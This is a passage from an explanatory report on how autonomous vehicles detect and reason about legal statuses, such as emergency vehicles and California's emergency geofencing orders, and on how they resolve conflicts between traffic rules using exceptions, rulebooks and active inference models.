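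Even with the right clauses, the model has to apply them together. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules from five countries, including rules on yielding to emergency vehicles. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 87% of questions about a single rule correctly, but only 44% when two rules conflicted. Guessing would have scored 25%, and human drivers scored over 98% on a sample. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are better evidence of which questions are hard than of what a language model can do now.

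Ma and colleagues also compared ways to improve five smaller models. Step-by-step reasoning and retrieved rule text together raised average scores by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Adding training on the benchmark's questions brought the total gain to between 22 and 30 points. Supplying the text of a rule helped much less than practice in applying it. Two other models trained on the benchmark planned paths closer to those of human drivers, although matching human drivers is not the same as driving lawfully.

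### Explaining, auditing and updating

If a robotaxi that stores statuses explicitly fails to pull over for an ambulance, an investigator can look for the step that failed. The investigator may find in the log that the car recognised the ambulance but did not register the siren, and so never derived a duty to make way. With a purely learned planner, the investigator could replay the scene with a louder siren and see whether the car reacted. This might identify the cause, but it would not show whether the car had treated the siren as creating a duty or as a sign of an obstacle approaching from behind.

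A language model can explain a manoeuvre in words and cite the section of the code. The explanation is easier to read than a log, but citing a section does not prove that it determined the manoeuvre. In π-NoCCHIO, investigators can reconnect the rules after a crash to find out which ones applied. This shows what the taxi should have done but gives only hints about why it did something else.

The approaches differ more when the law changes. An engineer can edit a counts-as rule or replace a stored text, and give the new version a start date, but a car that learned its rules only through training has to be retrained. In π-NoCCHIO, an operator can switch on or off a rule the taxi has already learned, but Alcaraz notes that adding a new one would not work, because the taxi has never learned what that rule requires. Retraining may also change how the car handles unchanged rules, so the company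 would have to test those again.

For a car trained on data, the case for written rules is therefore strongest in testing, where they can be slow and do not interfere with driving. The next most useful step is probably to give the planner explicit statuses as an extra input, as Smirnova and colleagues did with signs. The planner should also keep its raw sensor data. If a counts-as rule wrongly classified an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle, the car could still react to a large, loud vehicle trying to get past.

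## How does the car find out that a status holds?

A counts-as rule gives the right answer only if the car gives it the right facts. The car can get those facts by sensing the X, reading a record such as a map, or receiving a message from someone with authority. Sensors can detect an approaching ambulance's lamp and siren. But when firefighters in California close an area to driverless cars, the street may look and sound the same as before, so sensors may not detect the closure.

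### Sensing lamps, sirens and gestures

Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026), in *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, trained a neural network to find lit blue lamps in pictures from four fisheye cameras that together cover every direction around a car. On test pictures, its precision was 94.7% and its recall 94.1%, so about 5% of its detections were wrong and it missed about 6% of the lit lamps. In field tests it detected lamps up to 70 metres away. At that range, a stationary car would get 2.8 seconds' warning of an ambulance coming up behind it at 90 km/h, and a car moving at 50 km/h in the same direction as the ambulance would get 6.3 seconds.

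The network attaches a confidence score to each detection, and an engineer sets the minimum score the car acts on. Raising this threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 increased precision for clusters of lamps from 94.9% to 99.9%, but cut recall from 87.9% to 61%. At the higher threshold, the car would have almost no false alarms but would miss more than a third of the clusters. It would miss a smaller share of vehicles, because detecting one lamp is enough to detect a vehicle.

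These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in ordinary traffic. The pictures came from online videos of emergency vehicles with their lamps on, which left few chances for a false alarm. A car on the road may pass blue shop signs for hours without meeting an ambulance, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues also treat any lit blue lamp as a sign of an emergency vehicle "by definition". This shortcut is reasonable for their system, which alerts human drivers. They chose lamps partly because crews sometimes drive without a siren, particularly at night. In Germany, however, a blue light without a horn creates no duty to clear the way. The network detects one part of the X, and other software has to handle the rest of the rule.

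Emergency lights can also make the vehicle carrying them harder to detect. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with red and blue emergency lights flashing on the Civic for the second half. They ran several widely used object detectors on the footage. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights were on, the scores fluctuated, and those of three detectors fell below 0.4 at times. One detector's score for the Civic was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

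The cause was glare, which changed from frame to frame as the lights flashed and did the most harm in the dark. Software that tracks objects between frames did not solve the problem. Existing programs for removing glare made the pictures clearer but barely improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers' remedy adds a glare filter and a second detector retrained on pictures of emergency lights. With two of the detectors tested, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33.

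Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so their result shows a weakness in a common type of software, not the cause of any particular crash. A car with lidar or radar should still detect that something is there.

If the program added the status "emergency vehicle" whenever the confidence score rose above a threshold and removed it whenever the score fell below, a fluctuating score could switch the status on and off several times a second, and the car might repeatedly start and stop pulling over. An engineer could prevent this by requiring a higher score to add the status than to keep it, and by removing the status only after the score has stayed low for a second or two.

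Microphones can pick up a siren from around a corner, where the vehicle's lamps are hidden from the cameras, and cameras can detect the lamps when the siren is off. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues cite a system by Tran and Tsai that combines sound and images so that it still works when one of them is poor.

The meaning of an officer's gesture can depend on the car's direction of travel as well as the officer's pose. Under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an arm stretched out horizontally means "stop" to drivers whose direction of travel would cut across it, but not to drivers travelling parallel to it. Even a network that identifies the outstretched arm perfectly therefore can't determine whether the car has to stop without also using the angle between the arm and the car's path.

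The car also has to establish that the person is an officer. The convention requires officials who direct traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, by day and night. Their uniform is what Searle calls a status indicator. A bystander without one can make the same gesture, so a gesture detector has to identify who is gesturing as well as the gesture and its direction.

### What one alarm is worth

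Suppose an ambulance is near in 1 of every 1,000 moments. A detector gives an alarm in 95% of the moments when an ambulance is near, and in 1% of the moments when none is. These numbers are invented, but they would make for a good detector. In a million moments, an ambulance is near in 1,000, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also gives 9,990 false alarms, 1% of the other 999,000 moments. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are genuine, so after an alarm the probability that an ambulance is near is about 8.7%.

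A second alarm, if it comes from an independent detector, raises the probability that an ambulance is near from about 9% to about 90%. Each alarm is 95 times as likely when an ambulance is near as when none is (0.95 divided by 0.01), so each one multiplies the odds by 95. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 95 to 999 after one alarm, and reach 9,025 to 999 after two.

| Evidence | Probability that an ambulance is near |
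|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 8.7% |
| One alarm, while an independent detector stays silent | 0.5% |
| Two alarms with a shared cause of error | 15.3% |
| Two independent alarms | 90.0% |

The fourth row assumes that when the first detector gives a false alarm, the second has a 50% chance of giving one too. The second alarm is then only 1.9 times as likely with an ambulance as without one, so it adds little evidence. Two consecutive frames from one camera are an example, since whatever caused the network's error in one frame is probably still there in the next. A camera and a microphone have fewer errors in common, but a film set with a working lamp and siren would cause a false alarm in both.

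California's section 21806 requires both a lamp and a siren, whereas an engineer trying not to miss any ambulances would have the car respond to either one. With the invented numbers, a car that acted on an alarm from either the camera or the microphones would catch 99.75% of ambulances using both signals, with false alarms in about 2% of other moments. A car that waited for both alarms would have false alarms in only 0.01% of those moments, but would miss almost 10% of those ambulances.

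A program that waits to detect both the siren and the lamp also wrongly assumes that there is no siren whenever the microphones fail to pick one up. If a fast-moving ambulance has its red lamp on, its siren is probably sounding too, even if a passing lorry drowns it out. The legal condition depends on whether the siren is sounding, so the program should estimate that from all the evidence, including the lamp.

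How sure should the car be before it acts? Let p be the probability that an ambulance needs to pass, F the cost of a manoeuvre if there turns out to be no ambulance, and M the cost of not making it if there is one. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM, so the car should act when:

p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this with M set at 50 in each case. The costs are again invented.

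| Manoeuvre | Cost if there is no ambulance (F) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Slow slightly and keep a gap to pull into | 1 | 2.0% |
| Pull over and stop | 10 | 16.7% |
| Brake sharply in fast traffic | 1,000 | 95.2% |

After one alarm, when the probability is 8.7%, the car should slow slightly and keep a gap free. After two independent alarms, when it is 90%, the car should pull over but still not brake sharply in fast traffic. The thresholds also change with the situation. If the car is blocking the only way through, M might be 500 instead of 50, which would lower the threshold for pulling over to 2%, so one alarm would be enough.

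With a fixed threshold of 0.75, the blue-light detector would discard many weak detections that could justify slowing down. It would be better for the detector to pass a probability to the planner, which could weigh it against the consequences of slowing down or continuing.

Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of counts-as rules. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 90% to a vehicle being an authorised ambulance, 90% to its lamp and siren being on, and 80% to its being in the immediate approach. If these estimates are independent, the probability that the vehicle has right of way is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. A program that rounded each estimate up to "true" would treat the right of way as certain.

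These percentages measure what the car has found out, not the ambulance's legal status. A car that sensibly drives on after a weak alarm may still have failed in its duty.

### Maps, traffic orders and messages between vehicles

A record can supply a status that is hard for sensors to detect, such as the speed limit on a street whose sign is behind a tree. But the record has to be up to date, and some statuses last only a short time. The California DMV defines an "alternate route" as a temporary routing that the highway patrol or road authorities can set up in an emergency. It may let large trucks use roads that they normally cannot, and it exists only as long as the incident lasts. A driverless truck whose map updates overnight would have no record of an alternate route that opened at 2 p.m. and closed at 5 p.m.

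Digital traffic orders could shorten the delay. British local authorities use legal orders, called traffic regulation orders, to close streets, ban parking or set speed limits. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to supply information about these orders in digital form. A car could then read what the authority ordered instead of inferring it from the signs.

The order creates the restriction, and the digital copy only records it. On many British roads, a court also cannot convict a driver of breaking a speed limit unless signs show it. A car that followed only the digital copy could therefore keep to a limit that no court would enforce, and surprise the drivers behind it. An engineer should store the order and the detected sign as separate facts, and have the software report any mismatch between them to the authority.

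Vehicles can also report their own condition by radio. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a standard, EN 302 637-2, for "cooperative awareness messages", in which a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading between one and ten times a second. Four fields concern emergency vehicles:

| Field | Content | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| vehicleRole | The vehicle's current role, such as "emergency" | A claim to a status |
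| lightBarSirenInUse | Whether the light bar is on, and whether the siren is on | Two brute facts |
| incidentIndication (optional) | A code for a related incident | Evidence about the journey |
| emergencyPriority (optional) | A request for right of way, a request for free crossing at a traffic light, or both | A request |

The standard reports the lights and siren separately from the request for priority, which suits the law. If a German ambulance broadcasts a request for right of way with its siren off, other drivers have no duty under section 38, although a driverless car may still give way. The counts-as rule can use the siren field directly as evidence that the siren is on.

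The light field is less useful in California, where section 21806 requires a red lamp visible from the front. The field does not give the lamp's colour or the direction it faces, so the car would still need its cameras to get these.

Radio messages from ambulances are most useful when they arrive before the ambulance is visible. While few ambulances send them, receiving no message is very weak evidence that no ambulance is nearby. If 20% of ambulances had transmitters, silence would only multiply the odds of a nearby ambulance by 0.8, and a car that treated it as proof of a clear road would be wrong whenever one of the other 80% approached.

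A receiving car also has to know that a message is genuine. Under the European system, the sender adds a digital signature, which the receiver uses to check that the message came from the holder of a particular certificate and has not been altered. The certificate lists what its holder may send, including whether it may claim the emergency role or request right of way. This makes the certificate a status indicator, like a police uniform, but a program can check it far more reliably than a camera can check a uniform. A valid certificate does not prove that the siren is on, because an authorised ambulance with a faulty switch would send a properly signed false report.

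### Closing an area by message in California

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, lets officials order driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. It applies to manufacturers whose cars operate without a human operator on board. The procedure is:

1. An emergency response official notifies a manufacturer that they wish to start sending "emergency geofencing messages". The manufacturer has 30 business days to give the official all the information needed to do so.
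2. When an emergency occurs, the official sends a message that identifies a location and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it. The message includes an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. An official may extend the duration if necessary.

Emergency response officials include dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, a group that covers police, fire and emergency medical staff. The list is open-ended. The section and the state's matching regulations both came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

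An "emergency" here is a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burst gas main would qualify, but a marathon would not, even if it closed many streets. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would let local officials send such notices for major events as well as emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes the bill as a response to traffic problems involving Waymo's cars.

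The official can identify the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. That is convenient for a dispatcher, but the car's planner needs a boundary. If the message names only an intersection, somebody has to decide whether the area ends at the stop lines or includes the next block, where the fire engines may be parked. The company and the city could settle this in advance during the 30 business days.

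The location that the official identifies is called an "avoidance area". The regulations define the term for test vehicles, and California DMV applies the same definition to commercial robotaxis. In Searle's form, the rule is:

- **Counts-as rule:** A location that an emergency response official identifies in an emergency geofencing message (X) counts as an avoidance area (Y) in California, because of an emergency and for the stated duration (C).
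- **Regulative rule:** A manufacturer that receives the message must, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

This is an example of a status created by declaration. The official makes the street an avoidance area by sending a message that treats it as one, and does not have to put out cones or tape.

If a dispatcher names the wrong street, that street arguably becomes the avoidance area until the dispatcher corrects the message or the time runs out. A false alarm is harder. Britain's Emergency Workers (Obstruction) Act 2006 covers emergencies that a worker reasonably but wrongly believes exist. California's definition of an emergency has no such wording, so a lawyer could argue that a message about a fire that never happened created no avoidance area. The manufacturer can't check whether the emergency is real in two minutes, so it should direct its fleet to avoid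 the area anyway.

The status may also hold for one company and not for another, because an official sends the message to a manufacturer and the definition refers to that manufacturer's duty to direct its own fleet. If a dispatcher messages one robotaxi company but not its competitor, the competitor has no deadline to meet. A program that stores avoidance areas should therefore record which manufacturer received each message and when.

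### From a ban on cars to a duty on companies

The regulators' draft defined an avoidance area as a place where "operation of autonomous vehicles is prohibited" until the agency that sent the message let travel resume. The adopted version drops this ban and defines the area as one that a manufacturer must direct its fleet to avoid. California DMV's *Express Terms* shows both wordings.

| | Draft | Adopted version |
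|---|---|---|
| What the rule requires | No driverless car operates in the area | The manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
| When the status ends | When the agency that sent the message clears the area | When the initial or extended duration runs out |
| If officials forget about the area | It stays closed | It reopens |

Suppose a company receives a message at 14:00 and directs its fleet at 14:01:30. One of its cars is already in the area and takes until 14:06 to get out. Another is a kilometre away at 14:00, travelling at 40 km/h, and reaches the area just as the direction goes out. Under the draft, both cars would have been operating in a prohibited area, but under the adopted definition the company has complied, because it directed its fleet 30 seconds before the deadline.

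California DMV says it changed the draft after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. One objection was about how long an area should last. In a letter written with the city's police and fire departments, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), argued that having to clear each area would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time. Some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return to normal before all the responders have left. The agency wanted the statute's system, in which the order expires unless somebody extends it.

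Under the adopted system, if a busy fire captain forgets to extend an area, robotaxis may return while hoses are still across the road. Forgetting to clear an area under the draft would keep robotaxis off an empty street, which is safer for the firefighters. But the draft would have required officials to clear the area after every emergency, whereas the adopted system requires an extension only when the first estimate was too short. An engineer could reduce the risk of an early return by having the company's software prompt the official, a few minutes before the deadline, to confirm whether the area should reopen.

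Public descriptions of the rule are often stricter than its text. The California DMV's announcement says that cars may not enter the area during the incident and that any car inside must leave. It warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the company must make a car detour or leave within two minutes. The statute's two-minute limit applies only to issuing the company's direction, and neither the statute nor the definition sets a deadline for the car to be out of the area.

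A company should still program its cars to leave promptly, because its permit is at risk and IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that fines for long obstructions will begin in 2028. But the engineer should record separately whether the manufacturer met its legal duty to send the direction in time and whether each car carried it out, which depends on the company's own software.

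### Reaching a person within 30 seconds

Officials can also speak to somebody who can control the car. Section 38751 requires a manufacturer to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency response officials whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of the cars. The two-way voice link on each car has the same time limit.

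This gives a firefighter an alternative when the car fails to recognize a gesture. She can tell the operator to move the car back ten metres, and the operator can ask what she means, which a gesture detector cannot do. But 30 seconds is a long time if an ambulance is waiting, so the voice link cannot replace the car's own ability to detect a siren or an officer's signal.

The rule exempts commercial trucks of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) from the requirement for a voice device, but not from the telephone line or the geofencing duty. A police officer beside a driverless truck may therefore have to find the manufacturer's phone number before speaking to anyone.

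It may also be hard to tell whether companies meet the 30-second limit. SFMTA complained that the draft regulations did not require companies to submit data on their response times. It also complained that the draft set standards for keeping the voice link with passengers working, but none for the link with officials.

Officials also need to find out the car's status. The Express Terms require an indicator in the cabin that first responders can see and understand. It must distinguish between a car that is driving itself, a car under a human driver's control and a car that will remain stopped. SFMTA pointed out that the indicator shows only the car's current status. An officer who stops a car with somebody in the driver's seat may be unable to tell who or what was driving when it ran a red light a minute earlier. The officer would need a timestamped record to find out.

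### Trusting the message

The statute lets officials send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods" and does not prescribe a way to prove who sent them. A manufacturer still needs a way to verify the sender, because even a perfectly worded message creates no avoidance area if the sender lacks authority. The official and the manufacturer can use the 30 business days before messages start to agree on accounts, credentials and a callback number.

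A company may not be able to complete every check within two minutes. The formula for the ambulance applies here too. Obeying a false message about one intersection causes a few detours, while ignoring a genuine one could put robotaxis in the way of firefighters, so the company should obey even if it is fairly unsure that the message is genuine. A false message covering half the city would strand passengers and remove hundreds of cars from service, so the company should use the two minutes to call the dispatcher back about any message that broad.

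## What should the car do when two rules demand opposite things?

The car should first look for a path that satisfies both rules. If there is none, it should depart from a rule to make way only where local law allows it and only after checking that the manoeuvre is safe. Much depends on the place in two cases where an ambulance with its lights and siren on is stuck behind a driverless car. In the first, the car can make room only by crossing a solid line. In the second, the car is first in the queue at a red light and can make room only by driving past the light.

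### What the law allows

California has a written exception for one kind of solid line. Section 21655.8 of its Vehicle Code, in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), bans drivers from crossing the double solid lines beside a carpool lane, which is reserved for vehicles with several occupants. But when an authorised emergency vehicle approaches, a driver in the lane must leave it immediately on determining that this is reasonably safe. The ban begins "Except as required under subdivision (b)", which contains this duty, so no further rule is needed to resolve the conflict. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* lists the section's last amendment as 1996, long before robotaxis.

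The exception applies when the emergency vehicle displays "a red light or siren, as specified in Section 21806", although section 21806 itself requires both. Under a literal reading, a red light alone would be enough to make the car leave the lane, but the cross-reference suggests that both are needed. A programmer has to choose one reading and should record the choice so that a lawyer can check it.

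Section 21806, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), has no similar clause for red lights and requires drivers to pull over clear of any intersection. Driving into the intersection would not fulfil that duty, so the car should move as far right as it can behind the stop line, unless a traffic officer directs it through.

Section 38 of the German regulations requires drivers to clear the way immediately, but doesn't list the rules this duty overrides. Auto-Medienportal reports advice from the motoring club ADAC that clearing the way usually means pulling to the far right, though in a city it can make sense to move left into a turning lane. According to ADAC, a driver who sets off a red-light camera by entering a junction to make room generally need not fear a fine, and the camera often photographs the emergency vehicle too, which documents the reason. Because this advice is about fines,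 it doesn't settle whether the crossing was lawful or merely excused.

Staying put carries a risk in Germany as well. In a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2023), a Bavarian court considered whether a driver who had blocked a police car for at least five minutes had committed an offence under section 38. The lower court had not established whether the police were using the blue light and horn together, or what the driver did on noticing them.

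In the United Kingdom, Rule 219 of the Highway Code, reproduced in *Emergency and incident support vehicles*, already ranks traffic signs above its advice to let emergency vehicles pass. Motoring Assist's *5 Tips to Promote Safety for Drivers and Emergency Vehicles* interprets this as ruling out driving through a red light, and the Border Telegraph warns that drivers who do so, or who move into a bus lane, can get fines and penalty points. A driver who waits at a red light presumably has a reasonable excuse for hindering an ambulance.

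| Place | Crossing a solid line to make way | Passing a red light to make way |
|---|---|---|
| California | Required beside a carpool lane, once reasonably safe | No permission in section 21806 |
| Germany | No express exception in section 38 | Drivers generally need not fear a fine, according to ADAC |
| United Kingdom | No exception in Rule 219, since British law treats road markings as traffic signs | Not permitted, and drivers may be fined |

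In Austria, under JUSLINE's *§ 26 StVO 1960*, nobody may enter a junction ahead of an emergency vehicle except to make room for it. The exception doesn't mention traffic lights, so it may not permit a car to enter on red. The same section ranks emergency vehicles that meet each other, with ambulances first, then fire engines, then the police.

British law could change. In 2018 the Law Commission asked whether an automated vehicle should cross a white line or mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle through, as a human driver would. The Scottish Law Commission analysed the responses and counted 70 of 124 respondents in favour of mounting the pavement for this purpose, compared with 46 in favour of mounting it to keep traffic moving. Several supporters wanted to allow it only at low speed, and one suggested a limit of about 5 km/h.

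The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, told the commissions that the public already accepts a "hierarchy of rules", for example when a driver pulls into a bus lane to let an ambulance pass, which can bring a fine. London's Metropolitan Police wanted vehicles programmed to obey all relevant law, so that only a person in the vehicle who could take over would decide to depart from it. An empty robotaxi has no such person, so the ambulance would have to wait behind it.

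### Exceptions and priorities

Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, found that Dutch traffic law resolves many of its own conflicts. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, traffic lights over signs about giving way, and officials' instructions over all of these. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. In a case the text did not settle, the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the rule on special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides the other priority rules.

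A program can represent this in two ways. It can keep the rules and their ranking separate, as Governatori and Rotolo's logic does, or it can "compile" the ranking into explicit exceptions. For the Californian carpool lane, simplified, the two versions would be:

```
With a priority
R1: IF a path crosses the double solid lines
    THEN the car must not take it
R2: IF an emergency vehicle is approaching
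    AND leaving the lane is reasonably safe
    THEN the car must leave the lane
R2 defeats R1

With an explicit exception
R1: IF a path crosses the double solid lines
    AND there is no exception to R1
    THEN the car must not take it
E1: IF an emergency vehicle is approaching
    AND leaving the lane is reasonably safe
    THEN there is an exception to R1
R2: as before
```

Both versions let the car cross, and neither records a violation. Prakken prefers explicit exceptions for linking a car's design to the law. With a ranking, an engineer who finds a rule permitting a manoeuvre can't conclude that it is lawful, because a higher-ranked rule elsewhere may defeat the permission. With explicit exceptions, each rule lists everything that could defeat it. Lawyers could maintain a ranked version that follows the structure of the legal code, and a program could convert it for engineers into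 a version with explicit exceptions.

R1 and R2 conflict only if leaving the lane means crossing the double lines. If the lines become a single broken line 20 metres ahead, a car moving at 50 km/h could reach it in about a second and a half and obey both rules. California's exception doesn't require the driver to wait for a broken line. In a country where only necessity excuses the crossing, crossing early might not count as necessary, and the program could find the later option only by comparing possible paths.

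The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that adds a layer of exceptions to traffic rules in temporal logic. For example, a ban on crossing a solid line has an exception for passing a stalled vehicle cautiously. For accountability, a car can also log the legal ground for an otherwise forbidden manoeuvre. In Germany, a driverless car's log with a recording of the ambulance would serve the same purpose as the second photograph from the traffic camera.

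### A duty of care that points both ways

Written exceptions cannot cover everything, so traffic law also contains general duties. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic. According to Prakken, it prohibits dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids, and it makes an implicit exception to any specific rule when following that rule would cause danger or obstruction. Article 5 prevails because it is in a statute, while most of the specific rules are in a lower-ranking regulation.

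Prakken gives the example of a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a queue behind it. The car was obeying the speed limit, but Article 5 would have forbidden such driving in the Netherlands.

At the red light, Article 5 gives the car reasons both to go and to wait, because waiting may impede the ambulance and going may endanger traffic on the other road. A logic can apply an existing exception, but Prakken points out that it cannot identify when a new one is needed or determine what "danger" means. He suggests that government and industry agree on standards that turn vague terms into testable behaviour. For example, a program could check a standard that let a car move two metres past the stop line at walking pace if no crossing vehicle could reach it within five seconds, though these numbers are invented.

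Dutch law also has a general defence of necessity. Prakken's example is a driver who safely passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital in time. A similar argument might apply to a car in front of an ambulance, but it would be weaker if the ambulance could have gone round.

Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), makes some of this weighing a technical requirement. To avoid collisions, a car must detect the people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It must assume that moving vehicles can brake at no more than 10 m/s². The car's keeper must also prove that a human supervisor can release manoeuvres at any time. That would help a car stuck at a junction, but an ambulance may not be able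 to wait for the supervisor to study the scene.

### Breaking the least important rule

Rulebooks instead start from the car's possible paths. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), assuming that a car sometimes has to violate a rule "for a greater cause". Each rule gives every path a violation score, such as the number of seconds the car delays an ambulance. The rules are also ranked by importance, though the ranking may be incomplete. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule may outrank another, the two may be equal, or they may be incomparable.

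If making way and stopping at red could not be ranked against each other, the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this by sorting all rules into classes ranked by importance. To compare two paths, the program finds the most important rule each one breaks and chooses the path for which that rule is less important. If those rules are equally important, it chooses the path with the smaller maximum violation score on them.

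In the invented example below, avoiding collisions comes first, making way second and keeping behind the solid line third. None of the paths causes a collision.

| Path | Delay to the ambulance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane | 12 seconds | 0 m |
| Squeeze to the edge of the lane | 1 second | 0 m |
| Cross the line | 0 seconds | 1.5 m |

Under this ranking, the car would cross, because crossing breaks only the third rule. It would do so even if squeezing over delayed the ambulance by only a tenth of a second, since any breach of a higher rule outweighs every breach of a lower one. Most human drivers would probably squeeze over. An engineer could make the car do the same by scoring delays of up to two seconds as zero, so that squeezing over breaks no rule.

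A rulebook can start with a ranking of rules that many places share, then add rules or priorities for each place. A British version would rank stopping at red above making way, and a German version might do the reverse. But the ranking does not make a manoeuvre lawful. According to the 2025 survey, placing an ethical rule above a legal one in effect creates an exception to the law. That exception exists only inside the program, so a British company that chose this order could still face fines.

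An unmodified rulebook also has the opposite fault, because it scores the Californian car's crossing as a violation even though the law required it. Sartor and colleagues' simulation did much the same with an ambulance's lawful crossing. The remedy is to apply the legal exceptions first, so that a lawful crossing scores zero, and to use the ranking only for conflicts the law leaves open.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, sorts rules into groups whose order of priority can change with the situation. If the car is an emergency vehicle on duty, for instance, making progress may take priority over keeping to the structure of the road, so that an ambulance can drive against the traffic. An algorithm can also swap the groups' priorities to match the paths people prefer. This could teach a robotaxi to enter a British bus lane when the law forbids it, because the public may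 accept the manoeuvre.

A car can avoid some conflicts by planning further ahead. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is overtaking a long truck as it nears a "no overtaking" sign. A planner that looks only a few moments ahead stays within the rules until the car reaches the sign, when a violation may be unavoidable. One that takes the sign into account as soon as the sensors detect it can move the car back to the right in time. A car that hears a siren on its way to a red light could stop several metres short of the line to leave room to pull aside. Prakken argues that Dutch courts care more about how carefully drivers avoid dilemmas than about what they choose in one.

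### Crossing the line out of impatience

An earlier system made a car cross a solid line for a less noble reason. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance*, considered a car stuck behind a truck that is unloading furniture. The car has a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other, so strict obedience means waiting until the truck leaves. They built an ontology of vehicles, roads and rules, based on the driving experience of people in their laboratory. Its rule for the line lets the car cross when:

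- the car has stopped behind another vehicle in its lane;
- only a thin line separates that lane from the next one;
- the next lane is clear;
- the move is illegal;
- the car is "Nervous".

"Nervous" means that the car has waited long enough. A "Relaxed" car stays behind the truck. The illegality of crossing triggers this rule but doesn't count as a reason against crossing. The program has no rules for working out what is illegal, so the researchers listed the forbidden moves by hand. A companion rule lets a nervous car pass the truck on the pavement and, as printed, doesn't require the pavement to be clear.

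The software worked through two such cases in 389 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a stationary car. But it treats every fact as certain. Its logic also can't withdraw facts once it has added them, so another program has to update the scene between steps. The researchers had not yet run it on a vehicle.

To handle ambulances, an engineer could replace the condition "Nervous" with "an emergency vehicle has right of way over this car". The car would then cross because of another vehicle's status rather than its own impatience. The rule would also need a condition that local law permits the crossing.

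### A simulated car that hears a siren

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated almost exactly this conflict in *Normative active inference*. Their car is in the left lane and can make way by moving right, but the line between the lanes may be solid. The researchers made the car's preferences depend on the legal situation, instead of ranking the rules. They chose this design because they think law changes the context, and with it which of a person's existing preferences apply, but seldom changes what people want from one moment to the next.

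Active inference is a theory from the life sciences. An agent infers the hidden state of the world from what it observes, and favours plans with a low "expected free energy":

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far a plan's likely outcomes are from the outcomes the agent prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state. The model has three hidden state factors:

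- **Location:** the start, a waiting point, the crossing itself or the right lane.
- **First legal context:** "stay" or "cross", depending on what the line allows.
- **Second legal context:** "normal" or "emergency".

The car observes its location, whether the line is solid or dashed, whether a siren is on, and whether other drivers are honking. It always sees the line correctly at the waiting point and while crossing. It detects sirens less reliably, hearing one 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. Other drivers honk only when the car crosses a solid line.

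The car slightly prefers the right lane in normal driving and strongly prefers it in an emergency. In both cases, it strongly prefers not to hear honking. At each step it can stay or steer, and it plans up to four steps ahead. The researchers ran seven conditions of ten decisions each.

| Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | No | Moved to the waiting point and kept its lane |
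| Solid | Yes | Crossed confidently, despite the honking |
| Dashed | No | Crossed, with low confidence |
| Dashed | Yes | Crossed, with growing confidence |
| Solid, then dashed | No | Waited for the dashed line, then crossed |
| Solid, then dashed | Yes | Soon crossed the solid line, despite the honking |
| Solid, then dashed | Began partway through | Behaved similarly, but hesitated slightly longer |

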